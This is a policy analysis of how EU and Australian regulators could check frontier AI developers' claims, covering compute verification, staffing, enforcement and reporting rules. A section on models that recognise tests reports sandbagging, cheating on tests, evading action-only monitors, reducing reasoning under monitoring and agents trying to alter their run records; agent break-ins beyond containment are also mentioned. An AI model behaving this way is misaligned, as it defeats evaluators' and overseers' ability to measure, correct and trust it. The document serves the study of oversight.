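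The independent evaluation duty that Australian ministers announced in November would require developers to allow evaluations they can now refuse. Its value will depend on how much access Parliament writes into the law. If the duty covers only models on sale, with their filters on, the Australian AISI will be able to check claims about safeguards and little else. To find out about another Medicare break-in, it would need a right to search the developer's logs.

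## Whether regulators can check what companies tell them

Most of what regulators know about a frontier model comes from the company that made it. The company calculates the computing power that determines whether the EU's heavier duties apply. It also chooses and runs the safety tests, writes the report on them, and decides which incidents are serious enough to report. In November 2026 three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, told EU leaders in an open letter that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed the letter, according to Uuk. The groups want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, especially those about computing power and test results.

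The argument holds even if no one lies. A developer that would have to delay a release if a test went badly has a reason to interpret doubtful results generously. It can stop testing once the results look acceptable, or rely on a test of dangerous capabilities that its model happens to do poorly on. If no outsider can repeat the work, a careless company's safety report may look much like a careful company's, though the careful company will have spent more on its own. The duty to report still has some effect, because someone has to write the report and answer for it. But it may not make a company do anything it would not have done voluntarily.

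### What checking involves

Computing power is easier to check, because it depends on how many chips a company used, how fast they are and how long they ran. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, below the Act's threshold of 10^25. Its bills show that it rented 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Training usually runs at about a third to a half of a chip's top speed, which still gives between 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25, so the declaration looks doubtful.

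The company could say that it used many of the chips for smaller experiments, and the regulator would then need records of individual computing jobs. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand these records from the model's provider but not from the cloud company that rented out the chips. The leading American models are well past the threshold, so this check matters mostly for smaller developers.

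Test results are harder to verify. In the UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, an early version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. If a company reported that score for its own model and a regulator then got six out of ten, that would not prove the company wrong. Two testers who each made ten attempts with the same model would get scores at least three apart about a quarter of the time by chance. More attempts would make the scores more reliable, but each one uses computing time. Scores also depend on how skilfully the testers instruct the model, which tools they give it and how long they let it run. To show that a company has underestimated its model, a regulator needs people who can get better results from the model than the company's staff did.

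Incident reports may be the hardest company statements to check. OpenAI had to correct its first account of what its agent took from the Medicare portal. Services Australia could inspect its own portal, but only OpenAI had the agent's records.

### Staff and money

Because the AI Office is part of a Commission department, staff numbers are the clearest measure of its capacity. Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). More than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The two counts may treat support staff or vacancies differently. The Associated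 Press reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

The Australian government has set aside A$29.9 million for the Australian AISI. Merchant's figure of A$7.5 million a year is that sum divided over four years. The British figures below come from a press release by Good Ancestors, an Australian group that had campaigned for the institute, published on EIN Presswire as *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). US dollar conversions are approximate.

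| Body | Staff or yearly spending | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, all units | More than 140 staff | June 2026 |
| AI Office, safety unit | 36 staff, or just over 40 by Virkkunen's count | June and July 2026 |
| AI Office, additional posts | 38 | July 2026 |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million (US$90 million) | November 2025 |
| Australian AISI | A$7.5 million (US$5 million) | 2026 |
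| Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle | US$450 billion on AI | 2026, expected |

The five companies spend as much in two hours as the UK AISI does in a year, but most of their money goes on data centres, which a regulator doesn't need. Their spending on safety tests would be a fairer comparison, but they don't publish it in a comparable form. Even so, a company can outbid any of these public bodies for a skilled tester at negligible cost to itself.

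Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, so that figure should be compared with the safety unit and perhaps some of the office's lawyers, not with all 140 staff. If all 38 of the new people joined the unit, it would have 75 to 80, about half the target with more than three years to go. That would be faster than the steady growth needed to reach the target, but AP's report does not specify their unit, and the office has other work for them. Since July it has also supervised products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which Lawfare expected to make the shortage worse.

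A target of this kind is a judgement about future workload, which depends on how many models companies release and how closely the office means to look at each. Pour Demain also campaigns for stricter enforcement, but its number is similar to the one in a Swedish report, Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, which estimates that more than 150 people will probably be needed. The report also cites the AI researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate that about 35 work on the most powerful models today. Its target and Pour Demain's may not be independent of each other.

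Hiring has been slow. In November 2025 the AI Office planned to recruit 53 more people, partly to centralise enforcement, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The 38 may be part of that plan. *Dagens PS* blames the EU's rigid pay scales for the slow hiring. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that even with more posts to offer, the office would find few European specialists, because many have moved to the United States for higher pay and others prefer cities such as London or Paris to Brussels. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

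Australia's shortage is worse. When the government announced the institute in November 2025, Alexander Saeri of the University of Queensland warned that it would need enough money to attract sought-after staff and pay for the computing needed to test frontier models. Its budget of A$7.5 million will not buy much of either. Saeri's colleague Michael Noetel wanted the institute to have a leader with "credibility in Silicon Valley", since it would have to negotiate for access.

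Noetel had also led a survey in which 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to make AI safe, and 90% said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute working to understand its risks. Good Ancestors cited these results in arguing for such an institute. They are also a reason to fund it properly, because the public may be reassured by an institute too small to check much.

### The Scientific Panel and hired evaluators

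According to the European Parliament (2026), the AI Office and national authorities can ask for help from a Scientific Panel, whose 60 members the Commission chose for their up-to-date scientific and technical expertise. Members began two-year terms in June 2026, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. In mid-November the two met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which represents industry and civil society, to discuss how the bodies might work together, which suggests they are still working out their routines.

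The Commission can appoint members of the panel to evaluate a model. The panel can also send alerts, and Article 90 does not require the facts in an alert to come from the EU's own tests. If the UK AISI published a worrying result about a model on sale in Europe, the panel could cite it in an alert, and the Commission could then open an evaluation using powers the British institute lacks. This might be the panel's most useful role while the AI Office is short of testers, but it would work only for results the institute is free to publish.

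The Commission can also appoint other independent experts, and the AI Office has already contracted outside researchers, according to Digi24's *Avertismentele privind riscul ca inteligența artificială să „ne ucidă pe toți”*. Contracts avoid some of the hiring problem because specialists can work for the office without joining the EU civil service. But in Lawfare's view, there are even fewer qualified evaluators than the office's small staff might suggest, and many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working for or with the companies that make them. The Commission therefore has to check experts' recent contracts with AI providers. Strict checks could exclude some of the best testers, but lenient ones would make it easy for companies to object to any finding they disliked.

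Some EU governments want a permanent capacity to evaluate models instead. Finland and Estonia wrote before the Dublin summit in November that Europe needs to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently. In October Hungary proposed a team of independent evaluators who would already have security clearance and could start quickly, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. These governments probably don't think the AI Office already has this capacity.

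### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use, and recent models often infer that they may be under test. Even the best-funded testers have this problem, and more staff would not solve it.

A model can distort a test result in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, hid a note in a chemistry test for OpenAI's o3 model. The note warned that a good score would lead to deletion. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test, which researchers call sandbagging. A regulator who saw only the score would conclude that the model was not capable enough in chemistry to be dangerous. The set-up was artificial and o3 is now an old model, but the experiment shows that a low score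 does not prove a lack of ability.

The AI Security Institute found cheating in every model it checked. A model that exploits a flaw in a test may seem to have a skill it lacks, and a regulator could then restrict it for that skill. This mistake is less dangerous to the public than missing a real ability, but it would help the company bring a legal challenge.

Testers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch both problems. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, examined how oversight might weaken in audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. Taylor and colleagues report that UK AISI's December study found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were already weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

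The December figures come from a summary in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models had solved would take such a student about six minutes. These times measure the difficulty of the problems, not how long the model took. The results suggest that a model can now plan something fairly complicated without leaving a written trace.

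Recent models are also better at leaving a subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so it did not measure how often models do it in ordinary use. In a separate simulation, recent models were more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions.

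In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, but this doesn't show how often that affected its behaviour. Anthropic's own figure of 43%, which cheema discusses, is closer to what a regulator needs because it covers only cases in which recognising the test seems to have shaped a choice. An automated judge scored each transcript from one to ten, and Anthropic counted scores of six or more. The two percentages come from different tests and can't be compared directly. Anthropic produced the 43% figure with tools that need access to the model's internal workings, so even the best available measure of how far company tests can mislead comes from the company itself.

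The developers report similar trends. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. Its agents had also tried to alter the records of their own runs. These attempts were still visible in their reasoning, and METR, an independent testing organisation, found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in tampering with the reasoning, according to 凤凰网. This matters to regulators because an agent's records are the main evidence after an incident such as the Medicare break-in.

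The UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

### How much a regulator can conclude from a test

These findings make good test results less informative than bad ones. If a model refuses to attack a hospital in a test, it may have done so because it recognised the test. If it attacks, the regulator has learned something about the model, even if the model described the hospital as imaginary in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour in such cases as important evidence. Mythos 5 often attacked even where it acknowledged that doing so would harm real people, which weakens any objection its developer could make that the model would have behaved better towards a real hospital.

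A regulator should be readier to act on a failed test than to accept a passed one as proof of safety, because a model may pass by recognising that it is being tested. This complicates laws that rely on evaluation. Under the AI Act, a provider can show that it has met its duties partly by showing that it ran good tests, and Australian ministers have made independent evaluation one of their six proposed duties. If regulators treated a passed test as conclusive, they would favour the models that are best at recognising tests.

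The Commission can make a provider switch off logging during an evaluation, a power the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed. This only keeps the company from watching the test. The model may still recognise that it is being tested from the style of the questions or an implausible setting. Testers can make the setting more realistic, for example by copying real requests, but the most realistic evidence is what the model has done in actual use, which is recorded in the company's logs.

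### Whether a small regulator can manage

Defenders of the EU's approach argue that a regulator doesn't have to match a laboratory's budget if it can demand the laboratory's records, hire experts to read them and punish false statements. A tax office is much smaller than the economy it taxes, but most people still file roughly honest returns because they know the office may ask for receipts.

Car regulators have even dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that cut pollution during official emissions tests. In 2013 a small team at West Virginia University, with a tiny fraction of Volkswagen's resources, put portable equipment in cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found one model emitting 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted using the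 software in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models.

The Commission has some of the same advantages. Its first requests for information show that it is willing to ask for records, and it can escalate to an evaluation if the answers are insufficient. A company can decline to answer a simple request about a product such as ChatGPT, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, an incomplete answer can also bring a fine, according to Mondaq. AP reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. That channel could be more useful than several extra testers, because an employee may know which test the company dropped. However, most of the people with useful information work in the United States,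 where the Commission cannot compel them to talk.

Punishment deters a company only if it expects to be caught. Based on its 2025 revenue, OpenAI could face a fine of up to about $393 million for a misleading answer. If it thought the Commission had a one in twenty chance of discovering the truth, the expected cost would be about $20 million, which a company might accept to avoid delaying an important release. If the Commission thoroughly checked one answer in five, chosen without warning, the expected cost would rise to about $79 million, and the company would also have its reputation to consider. Checking a sample would take far fewer people than checking everything, which is a good argument against trying to match the companies' staff numbers, though the Commission would still need enough skilled people to do the checks.

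The comparison with Volkswagen is also limited because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software, so some people in the company knew the truth and could confess it. If a model deliberately underperforms in a test, its developer may not know. The company can then submit a false report in good faith, and fining it for dishonesty would make no sense. OpenAI's first email to Services Australia may have been a similar honest mistake. A regulator could require companies to look for deliberate underperformance and punish them for not looking, but it would have to know roughly what a competent search involves.

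No Australian law yet requires frontier developers to hand over routine safety records. The planned law could easily make it an offence to mislead the new regulator, but that would protect Australians only if someone in Australia could tell when a company had done so. With its present budget, the Australian AI Safety Institute would often have to rely on what British and European testers had already found.

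## Whether the powers will be used against American companies

The Commission began using its new powers over model providers three weeks after it got them, but by 6 December it had publicly used only the mildest, the power to request information. It may hold back from using the stronger ones for fear that companies will leave or withhold products, or that Washington will retaliate. A new Australian regulator would have the same worries.

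### Four months of enforcement

The first requests for information went out on Monday 24 August, the date Mätzler gives. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August as that week's news.

The Commission sent one set of questions, on safety and security, to about ten developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to Virkkunen's account in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. It asked how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also sent them guidance on how outside evaluation should work.

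Virkkunen describes testing by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models, but it does not say that outsiders must do it. The Code of Practice does require outside testing, with exceptions, so the Commission can press for it more easily with OpenAI than with Meta, which did not sign the code.

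The other set, on training data and copyright, went to companies that had not published the training data summary the Act requires or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq put the number of these companies at more than 30, but in Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, a Commission spokesman gives that figure for both sets together. That fits the numbers Virkkunen gave in October, about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright.

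The AI Office sent a further round of questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had volunteered documents about the summer's break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office judged those documents insufficient. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the office sent the two companies specific questions on Friday 6 November. Bloomberg's sources put the approach in October, and the office may have written more than once.

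The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

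Virkkunen asked because the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. Foo (2026) reported that both companies had briefed the Commission in July before going public. By November, however, Virkkunen conceded that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents had done. The July briefings therefore gave the Commission less of an advantage over Australia than they first appeared to.

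The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, and on 6 December *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no change in that position. The Commission has not announced any model evaluation, ordered measure or fine under these rules, but it does not have to publicise every step, so it may have taken some that outsiders don't know about.

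The planned cases would rely on the Act where its wording is weakest, because the break-ins happened during tests and the Act largely exempts testing before release. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but in October lawyers questioned whether the law reaches that far. The Commission has a decent textual argument that it does, because Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That requirement would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. A court would have to decide which provision prevails.

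So far the Commission has placed a small limit on two American companies by making them answer questions that went beyond the information they had volunteered. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies can tell whether the questions changed a model or a safeguard.

### Talking before ordering

The AI Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues, private meetings in which its staff go through a company's safety work with the people responsible for it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them the "first tool of choice". The office expected to hold more after August, and to use its formal powers where the talks were not enough.

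Meeting with companies has good practical advantages. It takes less of the office's scarce staff time than a formal investigation, and engineers may explain in conversation what a lawyer would leave out of a written reply. If the company agrees to fix something, the fix can take effect without a court case. Companies also gain by taking part. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the August requests left out some providers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

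The talks worked least well with the larger providers, which matter most. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March an AI Office official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, so the complaint shows how companies responded without the threat of a penalty. The disappointing documents on the summer's incidents are better evidence, because the Commission had its full powers by the time it judged them.

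Because the talks are private, outsiders also cannot tell a company that has changed its practices from one that has only argued well. Nor can other developers learn what the office will accept, as they could from a published decision.

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups sent a letter urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", Soares reported. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Six months from 2 August 2026 is early February 2027, so the Commission could open proceedings in January and still be within that period, but it would almost certainly not impose a fine or issue an order by then.

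### What happened in earlier cases

The Commission has already fined an American technology company under a similar law, the Digital Services Act. It opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and two years later, on 5 December 2025, fined the company €120 million for misleading users with its paid blue checkmarks, publishing too little about its advertising and denying researchers access to public data. This was the first fine under that law.

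X's February 2026 appeal to the EU's General Court is still pending. But X has also relabelled its checkmarks "premium" instead of "verified", and in July the Commission accepted its plan to give researchers more data, subject to an independent audit, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*. This is good evidence that the EU can set a limit on an American firm, because X complied after objecting. However, the changes cost X little, and none of them involved an AI model.

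An appeal could last for years. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The General Court upheld the decision in 2021, and the EU's highest court did so in 2024. Companies sometimes win, as Intel did in 2022 when the General Court cancelled most of a 2009 decision against it, including a €1.06 billion fine. An AI developer with a plausible argument about the research exemption would have good reason to appeal.

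The inquiry into Grok, the chatbot built into X, is closer to the AI Act's subject. The Commission sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, some of them about antisemitic posts the chatbot had written that summer, according to IT-Online. Around the new year, users got Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. On 26 January, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU.

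Brussels opened its investigation four months after sending X its questions, and the scandal probably did more than X's answers to prompt it. X had already restricted the feature by then, announcing in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Britain's online safety regulator had opened an investigation before that announcement, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, so Brussels cannot take credit for the change.

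European privacy regulators have moved much faster, though under a different law. Italy's order of March 2023 led OpenAI to add safeguards to ChatGPT within about four weeks. The Italian authority didn't announce a fine until December 2024, almost 21 months after the order. OpenAI said the €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025.

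In August 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok. X called the demand unwarranted but agreed within days to stop using the posts in dispute, and made the promise permanent in September.

In both privacy cases the regulator asked early for a specific change, and the company made it before any court had decided who was right. The Commission could do something similar with the interim measures in its July regulation, if they survive a legal challenge. An investigation that takes two years to reach a fine would be too slow for a frontier model.

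### Companies that hold products back

Sam Altman threatened in May 2023 that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Since then, American companies have mostly delayed products in the EU or released them there without some parts.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
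| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information first |
| Anthropic's Claude app | July 2023 | May 2024 | Anthropic gave no detailed reason |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Ireland's privacy regulator objected to training on users' posts |
| Meta's image-reading Llama models | September 2024 | Withheld at release | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |
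| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple blamed EU competition rules |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI gave no detailed reason |

The delays ranged from about two to 18 months, and five of the six products eventually arrived. In the sixth case, Meta's licence kept European companies from using the models directly, but Europeans could still use products that others built with them.

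The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so they did not directly cause any of these delays. Where companies named a law, it was privacy or competition law. Some delays may also have had commercial causes, since companies often launch products that use a lot of computing power in their home market first. In that situation, blaming regulators is convenient and also puts pressure on them.

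Delaying a product that helps defend networks does more harm than delaying one that makes videos, and the models useful for defence are often the ones a regulator has the strongest reason to inspect.

Australia faced a sharper version of this threat in February 2021, when Facebook blocked news there because of a bill that would make it negotiate payments with publishers. The block also took down pages of health departments and emergency services. In response, the government amended the bill, partly to give companies more time to make deals before an arbitrator stepped in. Parliament passed the amended bill, and Facebook restored news after eight days. Google, which had threatened to withdraw its search engine, stayed and paid publishers.

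### Retaliation from Washington

The US government began objecting to foreign technology rules well before the AI Act's powers took effect. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Ten days later Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules aimed at American firms. In August 2025 he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies.

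Washington's strongest response came after the fine on X. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, citing the French AI developer Mistral as one example. The State Department then barred five people from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, who had overseen the Digital Services Act as a European commissioner, and the others were campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

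In September 2026 the US Justice Department asked the General Court to let it support X's appeal, arguing that the Commission had tried to extend its authority to American companies that were not present in its jurisdiction. The argument fits X badly because its European headquarters are in Ireland. It could matter more for the AI Act, which also covers providers based outside the EU. If the court accepted a broad version of it, an American developer with no European office might use it against the AI Office.

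The threats have not stopped the Commission from acting. It opened the Grok investigation seven weeks after fining X and about a month after the visa bans. In July 2026 it announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for large online platforms. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of serious consequences. ETV Bharat's *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X* (2026) reports that in September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called legislating to protect citizens the EU's "sovereign right" and said he did not expect the X case to affect talks on American tariffs.

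American pressure may have had more influence on laws that were not yet in force. On the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission announced that it would drop a proposed AI liability directive, and the Digital Omnibus later postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Virkkunen denied giving way to Washington over the directive, citing the need to cut red tape. European companies had also lobbied for both changes, so it is impossible to say how much American pressure contributed.

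Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be riskier than a case about checkmarks, because Trump has made American dominance in AI a central aim. The US government also has tools suited to this dispute, including its control over exports of American chips and models. A visa ban on a serving AI Office official would have almost no downside for the US government, and could keep the office's testers from meeting the engineers in San Francisco they need to question. However, Virkkunen notes that several US states are investigating similar incidents, which makes it harder to portray a European inquiry as an attack on American business.

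In Australia the pressure has centred on Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the US House Judiciary Committee, asked her to give evidence about what he regarded as threats to Americans' free speech. The next month Australia went ahead with its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which her office enforces and which applies mainly to American platforms. A year later Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care. Jordan will lose the chair in January, when the Democrats take over the House.

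Canada gave way in June 2025, dropping its tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, the EU about a fifth of the goods it exports outside the bloc, and Australia about a twentieth of its exports. Australia is therefore less exposed to tariffs than either, but Merchant's argument about managed dependence implies that it has more to lose in defence cooperation and access to AI.

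### How market size changes the bargain

Australia has about 28 million people and the EU about 450 million. Few AI companies publish their revenue from either, so this comparison uses economic output as a rough guide. The EU produces about 18% of the world's output and Australia about 1.5%. If a developer's sales followed the same pattern, it would lose nearly a fifth of its annual revenue by leaving the EU and about a week's worth by leaving Australia.

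The calculation understates Australia's importance. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that Australians used Claude about four times as much as the country's share of the world's working-age population would predict. But even if Australia accounted for 3% of their revenue, few developers would change a worldwide product to keep it.

A large fine can drive a company out of a market, and the regulator then loses the service it was trying to make safer. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would equal about two months of European sales, and a company would probably pay that to stay. The Digital Duty of Care allows 5%. If Australia provides 1.5% of a company's sales, that is more than three years of Australian revenue, and the company might save money by leaving. The threat of such a fine may still work if the company expects to avoid it by complying.

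Whether a company obeys an order probably depends more on the cost of complying than on the size of the market. OpenAI added an age check for Italy, a country of 59 million people, because it was cheap. Australia can expect similar cooperation with reports, local safeguards and tests that companies already perform for Europe. It should not expect a developer to retrain a model or postpone a worldwide release for Australian customers alone. The EU might get even those concessions, but the Commission has not tried. No frontier company has yet had to choose between obeying an expensive order under the AI Act and giving up its European customers, and the US government has not had to decide how hard to fight to spare a company that choice.

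## What independent oversight would require

To complete all five steps against an uncooperative laboratory, the EU would need more people and a few more powers, while Australia would need nearly everything. The most detailed recent proposal comes from the Australian parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which both houses set up on 20 August 2026. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) traces the committee to an opposition initiative that the government agreed to support, so the committee's ideas have a fair chance of surviving a change of government.

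The committee had published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, by 24 November. Most of its 46 recommendations deal with copyright, data centres, work and the government's own use of AI. The few on frontier laboratories call for independent evaluation, reporting deadlines, penalties, more money for the Australian AISI and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. None is law yet, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* points out.

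British MPs did similar work in the same month. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's oversight of AI, from missing definitions of acceptable risk to weak protection for whistleblowers.

### Notice of models and incidents

A regulator has to know that a model exists before examining it. The AI Act already makes companies notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, but the Act is hard to apply to a model that a company never sells, such as the one behind the Medicare break-in. The simplest fix is to attach the duty to the company instead of the product. Any developer that sells AI services in the EU or Australia would then have to notify the regulator when it starts a training run that it expects to pass the threshold, when it first connects the new model to the internet for its own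 use, and 30 days before a release. The EU would have to amend Article 2 of the Act to protect the rule on internal use from legal challenge.

The 30-day review should be tolerable because Washington's June order already envisages government access for up to that long, and the two reviews could run at the same time.

Someone also has to read and understand the notices. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warn on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the AI Office's staff are excellent but few and always working to urgent deadlines, so it is "nobody's job" to follow the AI frontier and think about what it means for the office. They want a technical foresight unit to do this.

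Independent oversight would require fixed deadlines for incident reports. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that the committee's October letter asked for clear deadlines but did not specify them. The EU's NIS2 directive on network security provides a tested model. It gives organisations such as hospitals and power companies 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice and a month for a final report. Under those rules, Australia would have had a warning of the Medicare break-in by 13 August, four weeks before OpenAI's email. The warning would also have to go to a staffed desk.

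A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. The law would therefore also have to make developers search the logs of any agent that can reach the internet, within days of each run. This would be manageable. Jason Kwon told the inquiry in October that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). He also said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting in Australia.

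The voluntary alternative is limited. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as narrow and its use as unclear. The institute found no information about how OpenAI handled serious incident reports.

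### How far a report should protect the company that makes it

The October letter proposed wider "limited use" protection for what companies disclose voluntarily. The final report goes further. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators could not impose penalties based on information that a company is *required* to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. They could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found.

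Depending on what counts as an independent investigation, a company could then escape punishment for its worst failures by reporting them on time. Suppose OpenAI had reported the break-in promptly, and the regulator had then demanded the agent's logs. The regulator would have known which logs to ask for only because of the report. If the law also protected evidence that a report leads to, the regulator could punish almost nothing about the incident, because only OpenAI had the records. If the law protected only the text of the report, the regulator could use the logs, and companies would still have a reason to write frankly.

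The narrower version seems right, but a company should lose the protection if its report is late, false or incomplete. In American aviation, pilots who report their own unintentional rule-breaking within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA can escape a penalty, but the scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could similarly give companies full protection for reporting near misses and less protection where someone outside the company has been harmed.

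### Employee-like access

The committee wants evaluators to work inside the laboratories with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. Employees can try unreleased models, read logs, see results from abandoned tests, and hear colleagues' concerns. The Commission may already request every level of access that a company gives its employees, but only for a particular evaluation. The committee's evaluators would be there all the time, so they could learn of a problem before anyone knew to investigate.

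The value of giving overseers employee-level access depends on which employee is meant. Most people at a frontier company cannot copy the model weights, and many cannot see the work of other teams. A law would have to name the systems overseers could access, and a senior safety researcher's access would be a sensible benchmark.

Resident inspectors are known to adopt their hosts' views over time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at every nuclear power plant and reassigns them after seven years at most. AI evaluators would need to be reassigned much sooner, perhaps every year or two, because the laboratories they inspect are also their most likely future employers.

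In 2026, nearly all frontier companies train their models abroad. For these companies, the committee suggests meeting the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australian testers would rarely work in San Francisco and would rely on American or British colleagues.

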